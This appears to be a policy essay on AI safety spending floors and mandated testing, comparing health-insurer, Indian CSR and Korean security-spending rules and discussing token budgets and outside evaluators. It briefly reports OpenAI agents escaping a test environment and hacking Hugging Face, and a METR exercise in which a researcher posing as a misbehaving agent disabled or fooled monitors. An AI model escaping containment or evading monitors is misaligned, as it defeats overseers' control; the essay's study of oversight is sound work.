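Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety came second to products. Within days, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. TechCrunch reported that the company had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

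The reports relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not publish figures on the team's compute use that could have confirmed or refuted them. Leike's public complaint about a compute shortage makes the reports more credible, since a team with a fifth of the company's chips would have had little reason to make it.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team might have received much less than most people expected. The 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If that had been 100,000 chips, the team had received 20,000 of them for four years, and OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If OpenAI had instead meant to spread a single allotment over the four years, the share would have been even smaller. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify which it meant, give a schedule or provide for outside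 verification.

This case shows how easily a company can abandon a voluntary target when it alone controls the compute, defines the target and holds the records. It is only one case, however, and doesn't prove that voluntary targets always fail. The team also lost its leaders after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI's more recent shift towards safety was also voluntary, but it came after a group of its agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *Media Monitor*, the New York Times reported that employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training. The company could have paid for better monitoring then. A spending floor might have made the money available sooner, but it would not have ensured that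 OpenAI spent it on monitoring.

### Calculating a figure

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to estimate what society as a whole should spend. He starts with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice could be reasonable.

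Jones then uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher one. American estimates are often around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year.

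That is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. It doesn't show how much they should pay when spending might remove only some of it, so Jones builds a model in which people give up some consumption now to improve their chance of surviving. In simplified form, each person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest. The probability of catastrophe is δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If *u* is the benefit a person gets from consumption and *V* is the value of the future they will enjoy if they survive, the best choice of *x* is the one that maximises

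*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *V*.

People should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of safety. Writing *v* for the value of a life in dollars, this happens when

−δ′(*x*) × *v* = 1,

where −δ′(*x*) is the reduction in risk from one more dollar. The answer depends on how large the risk is, how much people value their lives and how well the spending works. There are reasonable estimates of the value of life and a wide range of expert opinion on the risk, but hardly any evidence on how well the spending works.

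An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that the risk is 1%, that a life is worth $10 million, and that spending can remove at most half of the risk. Removing that half would be worth $50,000 to each person. Suppose also that each additional fixed amount of spending per person halves the removable risk that remains.

| Spending per person that halves the removable risk | Best total spending per person | Yearly cost over ten years, as a share of an $86,000 income |
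|---|---|---|
| $100 | $840 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $5,100 | 0.6% |
| $10,000 | $17,900 | 2.1% |
| $30,000 | $6,200 | 0.7% |
| $40,000 | Nothing | 0% |

When safety is very cheap, the best amount to spend is small, because a little money removes nearly all of the removable risk. As safety gets more expensive, the best amount rises at first, because people still want most of the protection and must pay more for it. Eventually safety costs more than it is worth, as in the last row, where even the first dollar buys only about 87 cents' worth and the best choice is to spend nothing. A larger risk raises the best amount in every row where spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 2%, for example, the best amount in the third row would rise from $17,900 to about $27,900.

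Using a fuller model and a range of assumptions, Jones finds that in most cases the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States. This holds even if people care only about themselves and not about future generations.

Jones's result supports spending a lot on reducing AI risk, but it can't be turned directly into a spending floor for developers. If a company spent $15 billion a year on AI R&D, a one-third floor would require it to spend $5 billion on safety, and it would take 60 such companies to reach Jones's total of $300 billion. Much of that money would therefore have to come from governments and other industries, perhaps for defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The model also doesn't determine who should pay. Estimates of the value of life come from small risks to individuals, such as dangerous jobs, so applying them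 to the death of everyone at once is a large extrapolation.

### Can safety research use the money?

Many people who want more safety research doubt that a lack of money holds it back. Good safety researchers are scarce, and it takes years to train more. The field also has few proven methods that a company could apply on a larger scale. If a law suddenly required developers to spend five times as much, they might bid up the salaries of the same few hundred people, run experiments of little value or relabel ordinary work as safety. In the terms of Jones's model, each halving of the risk would be very expensive, and much of the required spending would be wasted.

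The Superalignment team's experience is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. The team had well-known leaders and a research plan, and by Leike's account it still ran short of compute. More chips would have helped that team, though this doesn't show that the field could make good use of a third of every developer's budget.

AI agents may also be making research less limited by the supply of researchers, because they let a company turn compute into research labour. This seems to have begun at Anthropic, whose figures show safety taking up twice as large a share of its agents' research compute as of its research compute overall. At OpenAI, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work by mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But very little of what they produced was high-level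 planning, so people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. A person also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

A company can move staff as well as money into safety work, and IFP's proposal covers talent. An engineer who has spent years training large models already has many of the skills that safety research needs, so the supply of safety researchers depends partly on what companies assign their staff to do. Not every good engineer will have good ideas about alignment, however.

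Some safety work needs relatively few new ideas. Once a company has built a monitoring system or a routine test, it can often extend it to more models by paying for more compute. A spending floor that counted this work would be easier to meet without waste. But a developer might then meet the whole requirement with monitoring and testing, without doing any more of the long-term research that Bengio and Hinton wanted. A separate minimum for research would prevent that, but it would bring back the problem of finding enough people with good ideas.

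## What happened when other industries had to spend a minimum share?

Governments have set minimum spending requirements for American health insurers, large Indian companies and South Korean financial firms. The insurers spent more on care, but premiums did not fall. In India, companies that had spent little on social causes increased their giving, but large companies that had been generous cut back. South Korean firms put a growing share of their technology budgets into security, but criminals still stole the records of millions of customers.

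### American health insurers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires American health insurers to spend at least 80% of their premium income on medical claims and on improving the quality of care, or 85% for policies sold to large employers. This share is called the medical loss ratio. Under the 80% minimum, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and spends only $79 on care must return $1 to its customers. The calculation covers all of an insurer's business in one state and one type of market over a year, so higher spending on one plan can offset spending below the minimum on another.

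Twenty-nine states already had a minimum ratio, but the median was only 65%, according to *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018). State officials generally checked an insurer's forecasts when it asked to raise premiums, but did not later check what it had spent. Even in states where the minimum for individual policies was 75% or more, over 40% of coverage in 2010 was in plans that missed it.

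Congress could therefore have set a higher minimum, but only up to a point. In December 2009 the Congressional Budget Office advised that a 90% minimum, together with the rest of the reform, would make private insurance essentially a government programme, so its payments would belong in the federal budget. This gave Congress a reason to stay below 90%, but it doesn't show that 80% was the right share.

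In 2010, the year before the rule took effect, 52% of people who bought their own insurance were in plans below the new 80% floor. Insurers returned more than $1 billion to customers for 2011 and smaller sums in the years after.

The rule gives insurers a reason to let costs rise, although Congress titled this part of the law "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage". It limits the share of premiums an insurer can keep, not the number of dollars. If claims are $80, an insurer at the 80% floor can charge $100 and keep $20 for administration and profit. If claims rise to $88, it can charge $110 and keep $22. An insurer below the floor has even less reason to economise, because it pays the full cost of bargaining with hospitals or checking bills but must hand any savings to its customers. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described a similar problem in 1962 among regulated companies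 whose permitted profit depended on their costs.

Cicala and colleagues studied how insurers responded, using regulatory accounts from 2005 to 2013. They averaged each insurer's ratio over the five years before the rule, then compared insurers whose average was below the floor with those that already complied. If both groups would otherwise have continued on their earlier trends, the rule probably caused any sudden difference between them after 2011.

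In the market for individual policies, the affected insurers had been about 8 percentage points below the minimum on average, and their ratios rose by 7.3 points more than they otherwise would have. Almost all of this increase came from paying more in claims rather than cutting premiums. Claims were 4.8% higher in the first year and more than 11% higher by 2013, an average of about 7% over the three years. Premiums may have dipped slightly at first, but by 2013 there was no sign of a lasting fall. For employers' policies, the estimated rise in claims was about 2%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

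This comparison cannot detect an effect that was the same for all insurers. For example, the rule might have held down premiums across the whole industry by reducing the threat that low-ratio insurers would buy out their rivals. The comparison does rule out the simplest hope for the rule, that insurers with high margins would cut their prices.

It is less clear whether customers lost out. The increase more likely came from insurers covering a larger part of each bill, or bargaining less hard, than from sicker people enrolling. Cicala and colleagues calculate that even if enrolment had grown by 20%, the newcomers would have had to be 42% more expensive to treat to explain it. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had in all likelihood lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs, which would leave patients paying the same premium better off.

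The law's drafters also had to decide what counted as care. Insurers may include spending that directly improves patients' health, such as programmes to prevent medical errors or repeat hospital stays. Insurers wanted regulators to include more of their running costs, such as fighting fraud, and insurance agents campaigned to have their commissions left out of the calculation. The regulators let insurers count the cost of fighting fraud, but only up to the amount they recover, and continued to treat commissions as overhead.

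Relabelling was a fairly small part of how insurers complied. Spending on quality was only about 1% of premiums, so an insurer could not use it to close an 8-point gap without attracting attention. Among insurers that would have owed a rebate, all the permitted adjustments together raised the ratio by 2 points more than they did among other insurers. That difference would help an insurer that was 2 points short, but insurers complied mostly through claims.

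### India's 2% for social causes

Since April 2014, India's Companies Act of 2013 has required large companies to spend at least 2% of their profits on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes causes such as education, health and sanitation. According to Khanna's *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, the law usually covered a company because it earned a net profit of at least 50 million rupees (roughly $750,000), but it also covered companies with a large enough net worth or turnover.

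India's original rule was "comply or explain", so a company could spend less than the minimum if it gave its reasons. Rajgopal (2016), in slides for Brookings India, lists fines of about $746 to $7,462 and doubts that anyone would enforce them. India has since made the rule stricter, and companies must now transfer any money they fail to spend.

India set its minimum as a share of profits, which reflects what companies can afford and has no obvious connection to what schools or clinics need. According to Rajgopal, critics on the left thought the government was handing its own responsibilities to business, while critics on the right saw the requirement as another tax in a country whose corporate tax rate was 33%, compared with a global average of 24%.

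In the paper on which Khanna's post is based, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) compared companies just inside the law's thresholds with companies just outside them. They also collected detailed CSR figures by hand for a group of large firms. After the law took effect, the large firms that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, and those spending more than 2% reduced it.

A company that gave 4% before the law may have done so to look generous. Once every competitor was giving something, its giving stood out less, and its finance director could cite the official figure to argue for cutting back. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because companies that give unusually large or small amounts one year tend to return toward their usual level the next, with or without a law. Still, a legislator who sets a minimum should expect some companies to treat it as the normal amount.

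In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017) estimate that the law cut the share prices of the companies it covered by 4.1% on average. They tracked how share prices moved when news about the law came out, and compared companies on either side of its thresholds. The share prices of companies that advertised heavily did not fall in the same way, perhaps because these companies could use their CSR spending to promote their brands.

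The 4.1% fall in value is larger than the direct cost of the rule. A company that gave away 2% of its profits every year should lose about 2% of its value, or about 3% if it paid tax at 33% and could not deduct the money. Investors may have expected the government to raise the 2% requirement later, or managers to waste time and money on projects they knew nothing about. The estimate may also be too high. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also reports an average fall in value, with the losses concentrated among industrial companies and those with heavy capital spending. Some profitable companies and makers of everyday consumer goods gained.

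The law's purpose was to move money from shareholders to other people, so a falling share price doesn't prove that the law was bad. Judging the law requires knowing what the money achieved. The fall in price does explain why companies resist spending floors and look for cheap ways to comply.

### South Korea's 5-5-7 rule

South Korea's rule is the closest precedent for a floor on AI safety spending, because it covered companies' spending on the safety of their own technology. It followed two attacks on financial firms in the spring of 2011. A hacker stole customers' data from the lender Hyundai Capital, and another attack crippled online transactions at Nonghyup, a large cooperative bank, for almost a week. In June, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) said that firms should put more people and money into security and that it would hold chief executives more accountable, according to Governance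 Now's *Financial firms required to beef up computer security* (2011).

The revised regulations set three minimum ratios, which gave the rule its name. At least 5% of a firm's employees should work in information technology (IT), at least 5% of those IT staff should work in security, and at least 7% of the IT budget should go to security. A bank with 10,000 employees and an IT budget of $100 million would need 500 IT staff, 25 of them in security, and a security budget of $7 million.

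Lim and Kim (2016) point out in *A study on Information Protection Manpower and Budget Adequacy* that the regulation required firms only to endeavour to meet these figures. It was therefore weaker than a true mandate, though a firm that ignored its regulator's published ratios would have had to explain why after a security breach.

According to Lim and Kim, regulators blamed the attacks on low investment and wanted to reach foreign levels quickly, so they set the domestic minimum at the average security investment of financial firms overseas. At the end of 2010, Korean banks were allocating 3.4% of their IT budgets to security. An average is easy to find and defend, but about half of all firms are usually below it, some for good reasons, and it shows what companies spend rather than how much is enough.

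A minimum based on the industry average also goes out of date. By 2014 financial firms worldwide were devoting 9.6% of their IT spending to security, and Lim and Kim proposed raising the Korean minimum to 9%. A regulator who kept raising the minimum in line with the average could push it up indefinitely, because each increase would also raise the average.

| Year | IT staff as a share of all staff (minimum 5%) | Security staff as a share of IT staff (minimum 5%) | Security as a share of the IT budget (minimum 7%) |
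|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.4% | 5.4% | No figure |
| 2013 | 3.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 2014 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 10.3% |

The table gives central bank figures for South Korean financial firms, as reported by Lim and Kim. Firms as a group comfortably passed the two security ratios but never reached 5% for IT staff. This shortfall made the second ratio easier to pass, because a firm with fewer IT staff needs fewer security staff to make up 5% of them. Even so, the number of security staff rose from 447 to 770 in two years.

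The rule may have caused only part of this growth. Nobody can compare these firms with similar Korean firms that were not subject to the rule, and security's share of IT staff was also rising worldwide. Across all industries, it went from 4.1% at the end of 2012 to 7.7% in 2014.

Korean financial firms relied heavily on contractors, so regulators had to decide whether to count them toward the staffing ratio. Without a limit, a firm could have met the ratio by hiring more contractors. Choi, Yun and Lee (2014), in *A Study on IT Outsourcing Policy Based on Operational Risks*, explain that a firm could count outside IT staff only up to the number of its own. In June 2013 the card companies together had 661 IT employees and 1,069 contractors. If the companies were treated as a single firm, they could have counted 661 of the contractors but not the other 408.

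The ratios left a different gap at cooperative banks. Nonghyup's local cooperatives had about 63,000 employees, enough to require 158 security staff, but they left most of their IT to a central federation. The federation's staffing requirement was based only on its own employees, and Lim and Kim found that it had no security staff dedicated to the cooperatives. An AI developer could create the same gap by training its models in one company and employing its safety staff in another, unless the law treated the two as one.

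In January 2014 prosecutors announced that details of about 100 million credit card accounts had leaked from three card companies, according to the FSC. A contractor working for a credit-rating company was responsible. The 5-5-7 rule governed how many security staff a firm employed and how much it budgeted for security, but not which outsiders could copy its files. Choi and colleagues doubted that the ratios could show whether firms trained contractors properly or limited their access.

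Another problem was that the rule applied to budgets, and a company does not have to spend everything it budgets. 황 (2026) reported in *은행들 “사이버 위협 대응” 말뿐… 예산만 배정, 집행은 뒷전*, a newspaper article based on regulatory data, that eight South Korean banks raised their security budgets by 6.2% in 2025 but spent only 69% of them, down from 74.5% in 2023. Woori Bank spent 54%. The banks said that projects had run late and that some of the money had moved into the following year. If a bank budgeted 10% of its IT money for security, spent 54% of that and spent the rest of its IT budget in full, it would meet a 7% minimum based on budgets even though security made up less than 6% of its actual IT spending.

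In 2025 a breach at Lotte Card, one of the three companies in the 2014 leak, revived the argument about security spending. Its security budget had fallen from 14.2% of its IT budget in 2020 to 9%, the steepest drop among the eight main card companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card's Information Security Budget Share Plunged to 9% Last Year*. A 7% floor would not have prevented the cut, since 9% is still above it. Lotte Card's owner, the private equity firm MBK Partners, objected that the figure covered only infrastructure and left out staff, according to 비즈한국's *'To Avoid Another Lotte Card Incident…'*. Fourteen years after the first attacks, the two sides still disagreed about what counted as security spending.

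More breaches followed in 2026, but they have not made the ratios central to policy again. *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행* (도, 2026) reports that a rule proposed in November would require large financial firms to check their systems for weaknesses twice a year instead of once, and every firm to keep a full list of its IT equipment. Firms had often checked their main systems but overlooked the less important ones connected to them, an omission that a spending ratio cannot reveal.

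*이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진* (성, 2026) reports that the head of the Financial Supervisory Service also backs fines of up to 3% of revenue for firms whose poor controls lead to a breach, and is considering varying supervisory fees to reward investment in security. Since September, a separate privacy law has allowed fines of up to 10% of revenue for the worst leaks. A company can have its fine cut by up to 40% if it has kept investing in protection, according to *개인정보 유출 과징금 ‘3배’ 뛰고 CEO 책임까지…금융권 ‘조단위 과징금’ 공포* (유). The privacy law lets each company choose how much to spend.

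South Korean experts disagree about whether to go back to prescribing inputs such as security spending. In *탈탈 털려야 보인다… 금융사 보안의 민낯* (김, 2026), the security professor Youm Heung-youl argues that financial firms should have to publish their security spending, which the law does not currently require, so that they compete to raise it. Lim Jong-in, another professor, argues that AI is improving too fast for detailed rules, and that firms that only comply with them will lose to attackers.

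### How a developer could meet a 10% floor

Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion a year on R&D, including $600 million (6%) on safety, and a new law requires it to spend at least 10% on safety. The developer could move $400 million from other research to safety. If it instead kept its other research spending unchanged and added new money for safety, it would need about $444 million, because the new money also increases the R&D total.

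It could also comply without doing any more safety work. It could relabel $400 million of existing research as safety, or have $4 billion of other spending excluded from the legal definition of R&D, so that its $600 million made up 10% of the remaining $6 billion.

| Response | Actual safety work | Actual other R&D | Reported safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $600 million | $9.4 billion | 6% |
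| Shift $400 million to safety | $1 billion | $9 billion | 10% |
| Add $444 million for safety | $1.044 billion | $9.4 billion | 10% |
| Relabel $400 million as safety | $600 million | $9.4 billion | 10% |
| Move $4 billion out of the definition | $600 million | $9.4 billion | 10% |

For any developer, let *T* be total R&D, *s* the present safety share and *f* the floor. To reach the floor, the developer must shift (*f* − *s*)*T* of its other R&D to safety or relabel it as safety, add (*f* − *s*)*T* / (1 − *f*) in new safety spending, or remove (*f* − *s*)*T* / *f* of non-safety spending from the R&D total. A higher floor makes removal harder to hide. With a floor of one third, this developer would have to stop counting $8.2 billion, or 82% of its R&D, as research, which an auditor would easily notice.

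A developer facing a 10% floor can combine two methods so that neither looks outrageous. For example, a developer that spends $600 million out of $10 billion on safety could relabel another $200 million as safety spending and exclude $2 billion from the total, perhaps the cost of chips that also serve customers. It would then report $800 million out of $8 billion, which is exactly 10%.

A share can also rise sharply, without any attempt to cheat, because other spending falls. Dunamu, which runs the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Upbit, spent 8.7 billion won on security in 2022 and 9.2 billion in 2023, according to 비즈한국. Its security spending rose by about 6%, but security's share of its IT investment rose from 6.4% to 9.4% because total IT investment fell by 28%. If the total had stayed the same, the share would have been 6.8%. Under a 7% floor, Dunamu would have failed in 2022 and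 passed in 2023, mainly because it spent less on other IT.

Inflating costs is harder to spot than relabelling, because the safety work is real. Many developers rent computing from a parent company or close partner, or charge their own teams for it. Suppose a developer spends its whole $600 million safety budget on computing, and its parent raises the price it charges the safety team by 74%. The bill rises by $444 million and the developer meets the floor, but the team gets no more computing and the money stays within the group. A law could prevent this by counting chips or operations instead of dollars, but it would then leave out spending on researchers.

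A rival with the same R&D budget that already spent 15% on safety could drop to the 10% floor and save $500 million. If both companies ended up at exactly 10%, the law would have raised safety spending at the company that had spent less, but their combined spending on safety would have fallen from $2.1 billion to $2 billion. The Indian evidence suggests this could happen, although AI developers that spend heavily on safety may have stronger reasons to continue than companies that give to charity.

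### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An auditor can check an insurance claim by comparing the hospital's bill with the treatment the patient received. AI safety spending would be harder to check, because most of the work happens inside the developer and overlaps with work on capabilities. The vague part of the insurers' rule was quality improvement, which amounted to about 1% of premiums. In an AI law, nearly all of the safety spending category would be vague, so relabelling would probably be more widespread among developers than the limited amount seen among insurers.

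The insurers' motive for letting costs rise applies less readily to AI developers. A higher hospital bill allowed an insurer to charge more and keep more. A developer that wastes $400 million on poor safety research gains only compliance, unless the money goes to a related company. A minimum for safety spending would give developers a reason to buy cheap work that qualifies, but not to make genuine research more expensive.

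The aims also differ. Lawmakers wanted cheaper insurance, so the rise in claims was a failure by that measure, whereas the immediate aim of an AI spending floor is to increase spending on safety. The American result is therefore mildly encouraging in one respect. When the government measured actual spending and made companies pay back any shortfall, most of the money went where the law directed it. An AI law would need a different remedy, because rebates would not make customers safer. It could, for example, make developers pay any shortfall into a fund for outside research.

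Banks can also buy security in an established market. A bank that suddenly has to spend more can buy better software or hire a firm to test its defences, and can see from its records whether intruders got in. Long-term AI safety research has no comparable market, and its results are much harder to check.

Finally, economists could compare thousands of Indian companies and hundreds of American insurers. An AI spending floor would cover only a handful of companies, and all of them would change at once. A regulator could examine each company's accounts in far more detail than India could, but it would have no similar group of developers outside the law to show what would have happened without it.

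## How can a law require a set amount of testing?

A spending floor lets a developer decide what to spend the money on, while an evaluation mandate requires it to test its models or let someone else test them. But a law that only required testing would change little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major companies already test their models before release and bring in outside testers, and doubts that these tests constrain the companies. To get more testing than companies already do, a law has to set a required amount.

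### What a law could fix

| Quantity | What it controls | How a developer could comply without better testing |
|---|---|---|
| Days of access | How long testers can look for problems and follow up surprises | Hand over the model on time but the data and tools late |
| Number and independence of testers | How much they can cover, and whether they can publish bad news | Appoint several testers with narrow tasks |
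| Elicitation budget | How hard testers can push the model | Spend the budget on easy tasks |
| Frequency | How old the latest results can be | Repeat a shallow test |
| Waiting time before use | How long a new model stays out of use | Let the time pass without testing anything |

The number of testers, the length of testing and the total labour depend on one another. Six testers working for 20 days and two testers working for 60 days both supply 120 days of labour. The larger team can cover more specialties, such as biology and security, while the smaller one has more time to build a new test if it notices something odd in the first week.

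In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access was broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that the number of testers should grow as models become more capable. A law could set the ratio of testers to model capability, although nobody has worked out what it should be.

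Counting testers also reveals little about their independence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the company's three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has close to an employee's access. If a law required three outside evaluators without defining their rights, a developer could appoint three from the lowest tier.

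### Why the elicitation budget matters

Testers often use tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, to measure how much computing a model uses during a test. An agent uses tokens at every step of a task, as it plans, runs commands and checks its work. Most evaluations stop the agent when it reaches a token cap.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied what evaluations miss because of these caps. In *More compute, more capability*, its researchers gave agents budgets ranging from small to very large on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. They measured how often and how reliably the agents succeeded, how many tokens a success took, and how hard a task the agents could manage.

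| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Result of raising the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, current frontier | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Cybersecurity, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million | 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
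| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million | Up to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| Healthcare | Usual budget | Above the usual budget | No further gain |

The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

If a law sets a capability threshold without stating a token budget for the test, a developer can stay under the threshold by testing less. For example, a law might require extra safeguards for any model with a cybersecurity time horizon above eight hours. A developer that tested a current frontier model with 2.5 million tokens would report a time horizon of two hours and avoid the safeguards. If it tested the same model with 50 million tokens, it would report 14 hours and have to install them.

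Tests with small token budgets miss the most serious abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

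Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Among models released over the previous year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator relying on the smaller budget would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

These findings do not justify one token budget for every test. AISI established the link between a task's length and the number of tokens it needs only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and found wide variation between tasks. Extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. It may help much less in a biology test, where the agent often cannot find out whether its plan would work.

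Most frontier developers could afford a larger token budget. If a test has 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, and a million tokens cost $5, the whole test would cost $12,500 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $250,000 at 50 million. The larger sum is 0.025% of the $1 billion in AI spending that defines the FRONTIER Act's large tier. But a fixed number of tokens would soon go out of date, because models keep getting better at using them and tokens keep getting cheaper.

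AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it checks by testing whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. A law could turn this into a stopping rule. For example, testers might have to keep doubling the budget until two doublings in a row raised the score by less than one percentage point. The required budget would then vary by model. The rule would also need an upper limit, since some scores might never level off at an affordable cost. Testers who reached the limit would have to report that the model could probably do more.

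### What the European and American texts fix

The European Union has come close to specifying an amount of testing. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 after three public drafts, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the chapter, evaluators should have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, with at least 20 business days as an indicative period for most risks and methods. A developer that allowed ten days would need to explain why, but would not automatically have broken a rule.

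The chapter sets no comparable figure for compute or staff. Evaluators should have "adequate" amounts of both, including enough compute for long runs and repeat runs. They should also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. This requirement may be more useful than a number. If criminals can afford 50 million tokens per attempt, a test at 2.5 million falls short, and the required effort rises as tokens get cheaper, without anyone amending the text. However, someone has to judge what attackers can afford, and the developer does so first.

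The Code requires developers to use outside evaluators unless their model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

The annual audit in the U.S. FRONTIER Act does not require a set amount of testing, because it checks a large developer against the developer's own safety framework. If the developer promised tests with 2.5 million tokens in its framework and ran them, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the report to describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so an expert reader might notice how few tokens were used.

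Very large developers could also become subject to an elicitation budget through the rules for verifiers. The Department of Commerce would have to issue minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments within 180 days of the law's enactment, and these could include such a budget. Each verifier would also need the department to approve a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods. A verifier could lose its licence if it departed seriously from its plan or if new technology made its methods obsolete, so a token budget in an approved plan would have some force, and the verifier would have a reason to keep it current. But the bill doesn't oblige the department to ask for a budget.

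The schedule also matters because developers release models more often than auditors visit. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026 and two more models on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer that kept to that 48-day interval would release new models seven or eight times between annual audits. The bill partly addresses this in the top tier. There, a verifier would have seven days to report that new information had overturned an earlier finding, and the department could order an extra assessment after a model changed substantially.

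### How long a serious assessment takes

METR's review of research speed at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long a thorough outside assessment takes. It ran for about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI in the research.

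METR's staff received internal data on training, compute and the test results of unreleased models. They also held about 15 interviews and wrote a report of about 100 pages, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the preparations began earlier in the year, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The whole process therefore took longer than 11 weeks.

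METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. If it had stopped after two weeks, it might have published a view it later abandoned.

This study covered a whole company, so it doesn't show that testing one model takes 11 weeks. A narrow test of whether a model can write a particular kind of malware might take days. More time also doesn't guarantee a result that outsiders can check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR takes no payment for its work but depends on developers for access and tokens, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

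Longer access can still change what testers learn. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past the monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR judged that current models would find the same attack very hard. Testers with less time might have found the weakness without learning why it was hard to exploit.

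METR's estimate also affects how often assessments should happen. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, its models' capabilities will change as much between annual audits as they would once have changed between audits held every two years.

### Waiting periods and deadlines

A waiting period restricts how a developer uses a model but doesn't by itself require any testing. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, and recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security work, and Amodei's legal proposal would let an agency extend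 the period considerably (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

METR's review offers a way to compare these periods. If a new model had finished training on the day the review began, the waits would have ended as follows:

| Wait | End of the wait | Progress of METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | August 26 | Nine weeks left |
| 60 days | October 11 | 18 days left |
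| 90 days | November 10 | Finished 12 days earlier |

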